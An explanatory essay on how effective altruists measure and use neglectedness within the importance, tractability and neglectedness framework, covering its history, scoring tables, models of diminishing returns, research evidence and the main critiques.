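# Neglectedness: how effective altruists use the shortage of effort on a problem to choose what to work on

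## What is neglectedness, and how is it measured?

Effective altruists use "neglectedness" to mean how few resources, in money or people, now go to a problem. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find where a given sum of money or a year of work will do the most good, and neglectedness is one of the signs they look for.

Lead poisoning is a clear example. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds*, which describes how the philanthropic funder pools donors' money, attributes about 1.5 million deaths a year to lead exposure and puts philanthropic spending on it before 2024 at around $15 million a year. Tuberculosis and malaria do similar damage to health and receive more than a hundred times as much. Coefficient Giving's *Lead exposure poses a critical health challenge* gives a lower estimate of around 1 million deaths, but even then lead receives far less money relative to the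 harm it does. If progress on lead were about as easy as progress on malaria, an extra million dollars would probably do more good on lead, since the best opportunities tend to be funded first.

The "if" matters, and so effective altruists set neglectedness beside two other factors. Together they make up the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, or ITN framework. The usual quantitative statement is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that advises people on careers. It has its own names for two of the factors, and a question for each:

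- Scale (importance): how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
- Solvability (tractability): if the resources going to the problem doubled, what share of it would we expect to solve?
- Neglectedness: how many resources already go to it?

Strictly, the amount of resources a problem receives is its crowdedness, and neglectedness is the inverse. Writers don't always keep to this distinction. *Neglectedness*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines neglectedness as the amount of resources a problem receives. 80,000 Hours labels its column of neglectedness scores "Crowdedness Score", although a higher score means a less crowded problem.

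### From GiveWell Labs to a formula

The framework began as an answer to a practical question, how a foundation should pick its causes. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell described how it thought most large foundations went about it: they chose their causes "from the heart", and only afterwards consulted experts and evaluated grantees. GiveWell guessed that most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do came from that first, unexamined choice. Its new project, GiveWell Labs, would try to make the choice systematically. (GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and is now Coefficient Giving.)

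GiveWell looked for causes with a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and then asked who else might close the gap. A good cause should lack "constituents" who can get the change without philanthropy, such as customers who can pay a business for it or voters who can press a government for it. It should also lack other strong funders. GiveWell had heard of a philanthropist staying out of global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities there. It thought this reasoning only "partly valid", because it also counted good results by existing funders in a cause's favour. If they keep funding excellent projects, the cause may well have room for more money. So other funders were ambiguous evidence from the beginning, since they might have taken the best opportunities already or shown that the cause has plenty of good ones.

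By May 2013 the criteria had shrunk to something close to the modern three. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013), who was leading this work, planned to ask of every cause what the problem is, what the possible interventions are and who else is working on it. He wanted causes where philanthropic funding and presence were "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities". He expected to spend about 20 hours on a shallow look at each of many causes, and about three months on each of a few. He judged funding low or high only by comparison with what the cause seemed to merit, without any arithmetic.

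Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantified version of the framework in late 2014. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, 80,000 Hours' presentation of it also changed the terms from "importance, tractability and uncrowdedness" to "scale, solvability and neglectedness", and compared problems instead of causes. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that it was replacing its qualitative rating of solvability with the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources should solve. This let the three factors multiply cleanly.

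### The three ratios

In the quantified version each factor is a ratio:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale | good done / % of problem solved |
| Solvability | % of problem solved / % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources / extra person or dollar |

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness together cancels the middle terms. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, while "% increase in resources" is the denominator of solvability and the numerator of neglectedness. This leaves good done / extra person or dollar, which is the marginal impact that a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

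The neglectedness ratio is the fraction by which one more dollar would increase the resources going to a problem. If the problem now receives R dollars a year, that fraction is 1/R. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase on $10 million but a 0.1% increase on $1 billion, so the $10 million problem is a hundred times as neglected.

All of this is true by definition. A hundredfold advantage in neglectedness becomes a hundredfold advantage in impact only if doubling the resources would solve the same share of both problems, which is a claim about solvability that needs a separate defence. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that the product of the factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but he thinks that factors defined this way are no longer useful as rules of thumb, and that the definitions probably don't describe how people typically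 apply them.

### Scoring a problem

Spending on different problems ranges from thousands of dollars to hundreds of billions, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a factor of ten. Adding the scores then does the same job as multiplying the ratios. The main columns of its scoring tables, side by side, look like this:

| Score | Scale: healthy years saved per year | Solvability: share solved by a doubling | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Neglectedness: full-time staff |
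|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 billion | | | |
| 12 | 100 million | | $100,000 or less | 1 or less |
| 10 | 10 million | | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | 1 million | 100% | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 10% | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% | $100 billion | 1 million |

For problems that don't mainly harm health, 80,000 Hours uses other measures of scale, including economic output and the risk of human extinction. It says the rates for converting between the measures are extremely uncertain.

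Smoking in developing countries is a good example because most of the numbers exist. 80,000 Hours' *Smoking in the developing world*, which relies on data from the mid-2010s, estimates that smoking causes the loss of around 100 million years of healthy life annually, which gives it a scale score of 12. It estimates current spending at between $100 million and $1 billion a year, which corresponds to a neglectedness score between 6 and 4. The midpoint is 5, or roughly $300 million a year.

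The profile gives no number for solvability, only the judgement that progress looks "quite intractable" compared with the other issues 80,000 Hours prioritises. The remedies are well understood. For example, raising the price of tobacco by 10% through taxes seems to cut consumption by about 4%. The obstacle is political. In China, for instance, the government sells all the tobacco and gets 7–10% of central revenue from smoking. If we assume that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the harm, solvability scores 4 and the total is 12 + 5 + 4 = 21.

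One per cent of 100 million is 1 million healthy years, which for about $300 million works out to around $300 per healthy year. 80,000 Hours estimates that at a total of 20 points, one extra person working on the problem saves about 100 healthy years annually. Each additional point roughly triples that, so 21 points means about 300. If a doubling would remove only 0.1% of the harm instead of 1%, the total falls to 19, each healthy year costs ten times as much, and an extra person saves a tenth as many.

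So the guess about solvability matters more here than the uncertainty about spending. The profile quotes two estimates of what tobacco control in poor and middle-income countries received in 2008: at most $240 million on aggressive assumptions, and $79 million on more conservative ones. They differ by a factor of three, which changes the neglectedness score by one point. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires predicting the future, while the other two mostly require measuring the present. I suspect that is part of why people use neglectedness so much.

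80,000 Hours' *Global health* covers easily preventable disease in the least developed countries plus India, which causes the loss of 200 to 500 million healthy years annually. This gives it a scale score of about 13, one point higher than smoking. But spending is about $300 billion a year, which puts its neglectedness score below the table's range, at about −1 if the table is extended. The profile calls the problem highly tractable, but even if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, for a score of 6, the total is only 18. Smoking scores 19 or 21, and 80,000 Hours would treat the comparison as a close call because it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4 points. Some of its totals also imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it does not believe the real differences are that large.

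### What to count

Scores based on money and staff can differ. 80,000 Hours uses the lower score, on the grounds that most of the resources are in that column. A problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time workers scores 2 on money and 6 on staff, so its overall score should be 2, though 80,000 Hours gives this example a 4, which does not fit its own table. The two scores agree when a problem has about $100,000 a year for each worker, and in practice they are often close. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates around $400 million and 3,000 people, which both give scores of about 5.

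Measures of neglectedness also differ in whose money they include. The $15 million for lead is philanthropic money only, and Open Philanthropy likewise defined neglectedness by the attention a cause gets from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". The 80,000 Hours table isn't limited to philanthropy and also includes government spending meant to solve the problem.

Effort on a problem can be direct, meaning work aimed at the problem itself, or indirect, meaning work done for other reasons that also helps. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few institutes study how to prevent its causes, but much other biomedical research is relevant, and most of the progress so far has probably come from that research. 80,000 Hours once tried to count indirect effort and found it impractical. It now usually counts only direct effort and adjusts its estimate of solvability to account for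 the rest, because doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

The correction works as long as neglectedness and solvability are based on the same count of effort. Suppose a problem has $10 million of direct effort and $90 million of equally useful indirect effort, and that another $10 million would solve 2% of it. The new money is a 100% increase if we count only direct effort, but a 10% increase if we count both kinds. Neglectedness is therefore ten times higher on the direct count and solvability ten times lower, so their product is the same. Combining neglectedness from the direct count with solvability from the full count would overstate the value of the new money tenfold.

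Measuring neglectedness also requires choosing which period's spending to count. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years, so the relevant spending for the next net is what others spend within the same two years. A vaccine only needs to be invented once, so everything anyone has ever spent on the research counts. Future spending is harder to account for, and 80,000 Hours has no general method beyond considering which way resources are moving. Spending can change quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund* reports that the fund's first-year grants more than tripled the world's annual philanthropic spending on lead. That lowers lead's neglectedness score by about a point, and using the old $15 million figure would overstate the problem's neglectedness after those grants by a factor of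 at least three.

Counts of the effort going into a problem can miss some of it. Even obscure problems usually have somebody working on them, so 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year is spent on a problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. In practice, this caps the neglectedness score at 10.

### "Neglected" as a complaint

In ordinary speech, a neglected problem is one that gets less than it deserves. Neglectedness in the formula depends only on the resources a problem currently receives, whereas the ordinary sense also involves a judgement about how bad the problem is and what more money could do. Coefficient Giving uses both senses when discussing lead: it calls lead neglected because it gets so little, but describes tuberculosis and malaria, which receive billions, as still "neglected relative to their burdens". Karnofsky's 2013 test, whether funding was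 "unusually low relative to" importance and tractability, was also closer to the ordinary sense. Using the ordinary sense in the formula counts scale twice, because scale is already part of the judgement about what a problem deserves.

The complaint is also easy to make. *everything is neglected*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that virtually every charitable cause falls short of its ideal funding, and that almost any cause can be compared with something that gets more money. Americans spend $15 billion a year on ice cream, for example. The essay recommends comparing a problem with the other options a donor is seriously considering, and defining both as narrowly as possible, such as food systems and clean energy rather than "climate" and "education". The ITN framework is also best used to compare problems, since its scores mean little except as differences between them.

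Oesterheld instead distinguishes three meanings of "neglected": more resources would let promising work go ahead, you care about the problem much more than society does, or few people and dollars now go to it. He argues that only the first matters in itself. The other two are proxies, but he expects most people to use them because they are easier to measure. How well a low budget predicts good unfunded work depends on how quickly returns fall as money comes in, which can differ greatly between problems.

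## Why would a less crowded problem offer more good per dollar?

People who work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities first. Later donors and researchers choose from what remains, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. Feng, writing on the EA Forum, imagines giving cash aid to two countries that are alike except that one already receives £50 per person to reduce poverty and the other receives nothing. The same gift should do more good in the country that receives nothing.

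How strongly this favors less crowded problems depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Between two otherwise similar problems, the one with a hundredth of the resources would then offer a hundred times as much good per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt, who quantified the framework, gave two arguments for expecting roughly logarithmic returns.

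### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt started with problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it doesn't belong in this group because we could work out roughly what it would cost.

In his model a problem has a difficulty, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Since nobody knows D beforehand, the expected return on spending is the probability that D is no higher than the amount spent. Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading that probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between x, the least the problem could plausibly cost, and y, the most. This is a log-uniform distribution, and it makes the chance of success by the time spending reaches z equal to

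ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose x is $1 million and y is $1 billion. Then ln(y/x) is about 6.9 and ln 2 is about 0.69, so each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million adds the first 10 points for $1 million, but once spending has reached $100 million, another 10 points costs $100 million.

Those odds apply before anyone has spent anything. If people have spent z without success, D must be higher than z, and the chance of success per extra dollar becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). That chance is about 2.2% per extra $1 million after $10 million has been spent without success, and about 0.43% after $100 million. Ten times the spending cuts the value of the next million fivefold, where strictly logarithmic returns would cut it tenfold.

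The gap comes from the upper limit. If $100 million has not solved the problem, D must lie within the one remaining power of ten, and the next doubling has a 30% chance of success, up from 15% at $10 million. Past about $370 million, the value of an extra million begins to rise, because the model treats $1 billion as certain to be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. It gives a chance of α/z per extra dollar, where α is a constant that reflects how hard the problem is, so the chance falls exactly tenfold when z rises tenfold.

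This argument applies only when we know very little about how difficult the problem is. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. The example above, with a third in each range, slightly exceeds that limit. He also describes cases where the model fails. A project may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of work, so the first 999 units cannot finish it. Or a slow method may be known to work after 100,000 units, so much of the probability is concentrated at that figure.

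### A field with many problems

The first argument gives logarithmic returns only in expectation, since a single problem is either solved or unsolved. Cotton-Barratt's second argument is about the actual output of a whole field. Suppose the difficulty of the field's problems varies fairly smoothly over several powers of ten, and harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Then about as many problems will cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as will cost $10 million to $100 million. Solving the second group does as much good as solving the first but costs ten times as much. If researchers work from easy to hard, every tenfold increase in spending therefore adds about the same benefit.

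Researchers may not know which problems are easy, though. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field in which they know nothing and work on every problem at once with equal resources. He gave it 100 equally valuable problems, the first with a difficulty of 1 and each later one 1.05 times as hard as the last. The hardest has a difficulty of about 125, and solving all of them takes about 2,600 units of work. He then compared the value of extra work at different points with what logarithmic returns would predict:

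| Field | Total work done | Predicted fall in marginal value | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems | 200 to 1,000 | 5-fold | about 4-fold |
| 100 problems | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2-fold | about 1.4-fold |
| 200 problems | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2-fold | 1.9-fold |

Returns fall more slowly than predicted because researchers run out of problems. By 2,000 units they have solved 81 of the 100, and the remaining 19 get all the effort. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this is mostly an artefact, because in real fields more work usually seems to open up more questions. But he expects the logarithmic approximation to be poor near the beginning and end of a field. The poor fit at the beginning matters more for neglectedness, because a problem that few people have worked on is often at that stage. The argument also depends on the benefits being fairly even across discoveries. If one discovery is worth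 more than all the others together, the field behaves more like the single problem above.

### Evidence from research

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support for the prediction in data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research, and experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested a logarithmic law that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in 1978. The law fitted publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, except in the disciplines' early phases, when a square-root law seemed to work better. Returns still diminish under a square-root law, but more slowly. The result also depends on what you count, since new formulas and theorems in mathematics showed constant or even increasing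 returns.

Research productivity has fallen particularly steeply in drug development. According to Scannell, writing for the OECD, the number of new drugs that the US regulator approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Diminishing returns would produce such a fall, but so would stricter regulation or costlier trials. The number began to recover modestly around 2010, although each of the newer drugs has fewer eligible patients.

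The best-known study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), looks at a range of industries, products and firms and concludes that ideas are getting harder to find. In its main example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

An obvious objection is that a doubling is a percentage gain. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study that put the increase in researchers at 25 times, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as much density as the first. Measured that way, each researcher was achieving over a million times more than in 1970. The right measure depends on whether people benefit from the percentage gain or the absolute one. A charity that wants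 to prevent deaths should care about the number prevented, and it can learn little about that from a falling percentage growth rate.

The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that US productivity grows by steady increments rather than by a steady percentage. If research effort has meanwhile grown exponentially, and if research drives productivity, then each doubling of effort has produced about the same absolute gain, which means returns are logarithmic. But Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that firms now get more patents per unit of research spending, while firms' growth after allowing for their patents has declined. Patents vary enormously in value, so this doesn't refute diminishing returns, but it makes the evidence from research look less uniform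 than Bloom and colleagues' title suggests.

Based on this evidence, I think returns to research usually diminish, and a logarithm is a reasonable first guess at how. The evidence is much less informative about other kinds of work, such as running clinics or campaigning for a law.

### How much depends on the curve

Suppose one problem receives 100 times as much money as another and the two are otherwise identical. How much less an extra dollar does for the crowded problem depends on the curve:

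| Returns | Good done by W dollars, in proportion to | Marginal impact when W grows 100-fold | Solvability when W grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln W | falls 100-fold | unchanged |
| Square-root | √W | falls 10-fold | rises 10-fold |
| Linear | W | unchanged | rises 100-fold |

The last column uses the formula's definition of solvability. Neglectedness falls 100-fold in every row, so any difference between the curves must come from solvability. Someone who scores neglectedness from a budget and then gives both problems the same solvability has implicitly assumed logarithmic returns.

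Malaria receives more than 100 times as much funding as lead. If everything else were equal, an extra dollar would do over 100 times as much good on lead under logarithmic returns, but only a little over 10 times as much under square-root returns. Lead would be the better choice either way. But if one problem had five times the funding of another and was twice as large, the choice of curve could change which was the better choice.

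Kwa (2023), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that differences in tractability seldom cancel out large differences in the other factors. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rarely both large and neglected. That leaves a range of about 100 times, compared with 10,000 times in the 80,000 Hours table.

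Cotton-Barratt's model illustrates the lower limit. For each doubling to have only a 1% chance of success, the plausible difficulty of the problem would have to range over 30 powers of ten, or there would have to be a large chance that no amount of money could solve it. Kwa accepts that some problems fall outside his range, either because we have no plan for solving them, as with teleportation, or because returns are far from logarithmic. His argument is useful against someone who claims without explanation that a problem is 1,000 times less tractable than another, but it can't show that returns are logarithmic, because he assumes they are.

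### Thresholds and set-up costs

The COVID-19 vaccine is a hard case for the argument. When the disease appeared, nobody had yet worked on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected by the usual measure. But raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving it, because $2 million could not pay to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a much better chance. This is an example of Cotton-Barratt's problem with a large routine part, where we know enough about the costs to rule out success at low levels of spending.

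Small causes have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum user saulius (2020) describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He at first saw it as an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on them. He later saw a disadvantage too, because the first people to work on a cause have no experts to learn from and no organisation to join, and they have to persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. A donor who supports suicide hotlines in developing countries avoids most of these problems, because many people already know how to run a hotline.

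Commenters on the post quote others who had noticed the same thing. Oesterheld guesses that in most areas the first $10,000 is spent on organising, on setting priorities, and on interventions that later turn out not to be the best. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the returns as an S-curve, increasing while people work out what to do and diminishing later.

Competition limits how long a business can have increasing returns. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains that a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and expand until the savings run out. A charity that would be more effective if it were bigger has to convince donors of this, and many donors don't give on that basis. So a charity can remain too small for years, and we have less reason to assume that its returns are already diminishing.

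Feng goes further, arguing that even solar power, which attracts hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year, is still on the rising part of its S-curve, because more investment cuts costs and builds up the industries around it. I find this example less convincing. On a standard experience curve, costs fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, so each further cut takes more production than the last. Cotton-Barratt cites data on experience curves among the evidence for logarithmic returns.

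There are two good replies to the worry about set-up costs. The first, from saulius, is that the first project in an untouched cause also produces information about whether the cause is promising, which can be worth more than the project's direct results. The second is that early work can attract later money. A small grant that persuades a government to fund a vaccine should get some of the credit for the vaccine, which might restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. Early donors would have earned little of this credit for COVID-19, because governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million whatever those donors did.

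The size of the contribution matters too. One commenter on saulius's post suggests measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra dollar. A funder with $20 million may cover the set-up costs of a new cause and still have money for the good opportunities that follow. If the same funder divided the money among 40 untouched causes, it might pay 40 sets of set-up costs and have little left for anything else.

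### Leverage

In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) propose a different way to split the formula for cases where returns may not diminish. They note that a small existing effort is a reason to choose a problem only if returns diminish. With linear returns, the standard definitions also make a problem more "tractable" the more work people have already done on it, which is an odd use of the word.

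They replace the two factors with the problem's overall easiness and its *leverage*. If W₀ is the work needed to solve the whole problem and X₀ is the progress that counts as a full solution, easiness is X₀/W₀, the average progress per unit of work. Leverage is the progress made by the next unit of work, divided by that average. Multiplying the two gives the progress made by the next unit, as before.

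If a field will cost $1 billion to finish, each $1 million achieves 0.1% of the total on average. If progress follows the logarithmic curve from $1 million to $1 billion, an extra $1 million achieves about 1.4% when the field has $10 million and 0.14% when it has $100 million. Leverage, the extra progress relative to the average, is therefore about 14 with a $10 million budget and 1.4 with a $100 million budget. If returns are linear, leverage is 1 whatever the field's current budget. A field with a large budget can also have high leverage if unusually good opportunities remain.

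Leverage is closer to what a donor wants to know, but it is harder to measure than a problem's budget, which you can look up. Measuring leverage requires an estimate of what the entire problem will cost to solve, and Cotton-Barratt built his first model for problems where nobody has such an estimate.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

Feng distinguishes a second reason to favour neglected problems, which is that in a crowded field, somebody else may do the work if you don't. Your counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened anyway, and it can be small even where returns don't diminish.

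Suppose you give $1 million to a charity, and a large foundation responds by giving it $600,000 less than it had planned. The charity gains only $400,000, and the foundation has $600,000 to spend elsewhere, so the full effect of your gift depends on how much good the foundation does with that money. Similarly, if you take a job that had a strong second candidate, your impact is the difference between what the two of you would achieve in it, plus whatever the other candidate does instead.

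Feng suggests that in a neglected field, a new donor may instead draw the attention of other donors and so bring in more than the original gift. This depends on the field, and a cause that has failed to interest anyone for decades may well remain neglected.

Current spending is also a poor guide to what other people will soon do. COVID-19 vaccines had almost no money at the start but were certain to get a great deal. Hardly anyone was working on calculus when Newton and Leibniz developed it independently at around the same time, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not. But a field with thousands of staff can lack a particular skill for years, and a person who has it may be very hard to replace.

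## Is neglectedness overused?

Most critics of neglectedness accept that returns usually diminish. They doubt that a small budget is good evidence of a good opportunity, because a budget can be small for many reasons, and they say effective altruists sometimes look only at its size.

### What other funders know

The forum essay that compared charities with competing firms also models what you can learn from other funders' choices. You have a small donation to make, and the marginal impact of each cause is

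(p + u) × N

where N is the cause's neglectedness, p is its importance and tractability as you perceive them, and u is the part you can't see. Your perception is right on average, so u averages zero. If other funders choose at random, or by values unrelated to yours, N tells you nothing about u. Your best estimate is then p × N, and a cause that is twice as neglected looks twice as good.

If other funders share some of your values and know things you don't, they put more money into causes where a given budget does more good. A low budget is then a sign that a cause is less promising, which offsets part of the advantage of being neglected. In the extreme case, every funder has your values and full information, and they move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in every cause they fund. Among those causes, neglectedness doesn't predict how much good another dollar would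 do. Causes that receive no money are worse, because even the first dollar there would do less good than the last dollar does elsewhere.

Suppose returns are logarithmic and two causes look equally good to you, but one receives $100 million and the other $10 million. If the money went to them at random, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the cause with less funding. If fully informed funders with your values divided it, the better-funded cause must be ten times as good, and an extra dollar does equal good in both. If the difference in funding persuades you that the better-funded cause is probably three times as good, an extra dollar still does about three times as much good in the other.

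80,000 Hours accepts this objection's premise that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It expects bad reasons to be common, because it thinks society is far from efficient at doing good. *Want to do good?*, a chapter of its career guide, advises readers to ask whether markets and governments have good reasons for not making progress already. Ageing may be a problem they have good reasons to neglect. It plays a part in almost two thirds of global ill health, yet few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists believe prevention is very hard.

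The essay recommends looking for causes that other people value less than you do. Suppose other donors fund animal welfare until the last dollar there is worth as much to them as the last dollar anywhere else. If you care about animals ten times as much as they do, that dollar is worth ten times as much to you. 80,000 Hours uses the same rule to argue for helping future generations, whose interests it thinks society greatly undervalues. Better information wouldn't remove this advantage, because the other donors would still have different goals from yours.

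By this test, some problems that effective altruists favour look less promising, such as improving forecasting and institutional decision-making. Governments and firms would gain from progress on either, and universities would reward anyone who made it. If these problems still receive little work, a likely explanation is that progress is hard.

One reply to the essay defends diminishing returns by arguing that very cheap opportunities can't also be very large. Someone might be able to save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but $1 trillion spent at that price would save 10 billion people, more than are alive. The argument is good, but the model already assumes diminishing returns. Another commenter comes closer to answering the essay by comparing charities with shares. When a share is cheap, many experts have usually examined it, whereas a charity may have little money because hardly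 anyone has looked at it.

Inefficiency can also make a crowded field more attractive. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, cites Wikipedia's list of animal charities based in the UK, where only 4 of 76 appear to focus on factory farming. If most of the money in a field goes to weak projects, a large budget doesn't mean the best opportunities have already been funded. Climate activists campaign against each other over nuclear power, and the formula counts both sides' spending as effort on climate change. So neglectedness works best when people choose between problems without much regard for impact, but spend well on the problem they have chosen.

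### Counting one fact three times

If hardly anyone works on a problem, it scores well on neglectedness. It may also look large, because nobody has reduced it, and tractable, because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. The problem then seems to have three advantages, but all three come from the same lack of effort.

80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of the framework can lead people to count neglectedness twice. Suppose two equally large problems have logarithmic returns, one receives $1 million a year and the other $100 million, and doubling the funding would solve 5% of either. An extra $10,000 would solve about 0.07% of the first and 0.0007% of the second. Someone who judges tractability by those figures will rate the first problem 100 times more tractable. If they then multiply by 100 again because it is 100 times more neglected, they will conclude that the money does 10,000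 times as much good there, when the correct figure is 100. The definition of solvability that 80,000 Hours adopted in 2017 avoids the error, because both problems score 5% per doubling. In an informal comparison, you can avoid it by asking how tractable each problem would be if nobody were working on it.

Researchers at Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, object that the 2017 definition defeats the purpose of the framework, because anyone who can fill in all three ratios can already work out what an extra dollar would do. They instead define tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. Neglectedness then becomes one influence on tractability, along with political opposition, incentives and the need for coordination.

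Its procedure is to rank problems by their importance relative to the resources they receive, and then judge whether the other influences are strong enough to change the order. In climate policy, for example, nuclear power is more neglected than renewable energy but also less popular. The procedure gives a rough ranking with no total score. Critics replied that a problem with no resources gets an infinite ratio in the first step, and that the second step makes you ignore the level of funding after you have looked it up. The older ratios also have a practical advantage, since people may find it easier to guess what doubling a field's resources would achieve than what an extra $1,000 would.

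*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a rough draft posted in October 2025, defends the formal version by writing it as a product of derivatives:

dG/d$ = dG/dP × dP/dR × dR/d$

Here G is the good done, P is the percentage of the problem solved and R is resources in percentage terms. The formula is the chain rule from calculus, so it holds for any smooth curve, whether or not returns diminish. The draft puts the shape of the curve in the last term, neglectedness, but under the 80,000 Hours definitions it belongs in solvability.

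The draft also concedes that the factors aren't independent, so multiplying their expected values doesn't always give the expected value of their product. Its author thinks critics exaggerate the effect, but gives no figures. The effect could be large in the informed-funders model, where low funding is evidence of low solvability.

### Where a problem begins and ends

Any crowded field has parts that almost nobody works on, so how neglected a problem looks depends on how you define it. 80,000 Hours notes that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. Narrowing a problem is legitimate as long as you use the narrower definition to measure both its scale and its budget.

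An extreme example shows how the method can fail. Suppose helping any poor person costs the same, and we treat helping one particular person who receives no aid as a cause. Nobody works on this cause, so it is infinitely neglected, although helping her is no better than helping anyone else. Under 80,000 Hours' usual assumption that every problem gets at least $1 million a year, the same cause rates very poorly.

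A more common mistake is to define a problem broadly when estimating its scale and narrowly when counting the spending on it. For example, someone might estimate the value of improving institutional decision-making by including everything the world would gain from saner governments, but then count only the people who use that label for their work. This leaves out everyone else who makes governments saner.

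Broadening a problem can inflate its score as well. Suppose a project vaccinates 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as large, with the same budget. Its tractability has fallen by a factor of about 1,000, since the money still reaches only the first 100 people. But someone who relies on Kwa's argument that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 might lower their estimate of it by only a factor of 100. The unchanged project would then look ten times better.

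The boundary matters in *Climate Stabilization*, an EA Forum post from May 2026 by self-described senior policy practitioners. The post calls government capacity to stabilise the earth's systems "highly neglected" because climate policy focuses almost entirely on cutting emissions and adapting. That may be right, but it also cites trillions of dollars of economic harm, and only the harm that this kind of work could prevent should count towards its scale.

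One response, which *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes, is to measure the resources going to a particular solution rather than to the whole problem. For example, conventional drilling had not used up the gas deposits that fracking made accessible, so an estimate of fracking's early promise should have counted only those deposits and the effort going into them.

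Michael Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, argues that people mostly choose between interventions, and that they should use the framework only as a proxy for marginal impact until they can estimate an intervention's effect directly. In a reply, 80,000 Hours agreed for interventions with a track record, but pointed out that donors fund organisations, which may change what they do, and that an organisation in a promising area has better alternatives within that area. Funders who stay in one area also build up knowledge that helps them choose later grants.

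### "But that's not neglected"

In March 2025 Trevor Levin brought several of these complaints together in *tlevin's Quick takes*, a page of his short forum posts. He wrote that the concept of neglectedness had been "a disaster for EA", though he called this hyperbolic. He kept hearing "but that's not neglected" as a reason not to do something, both from individuals and in strategy discussions.

Levin proposes judging importance and tractability directly, at the current margin, and calls this "the IT framework". You would look at existing projects and ask whether you could improve on them or whether they miss easy opportunities. He thinks this is often easier than estimating how much of a problem a percentage increase in resources would solve and then adding up the resources, many of which may go to inefficient work.

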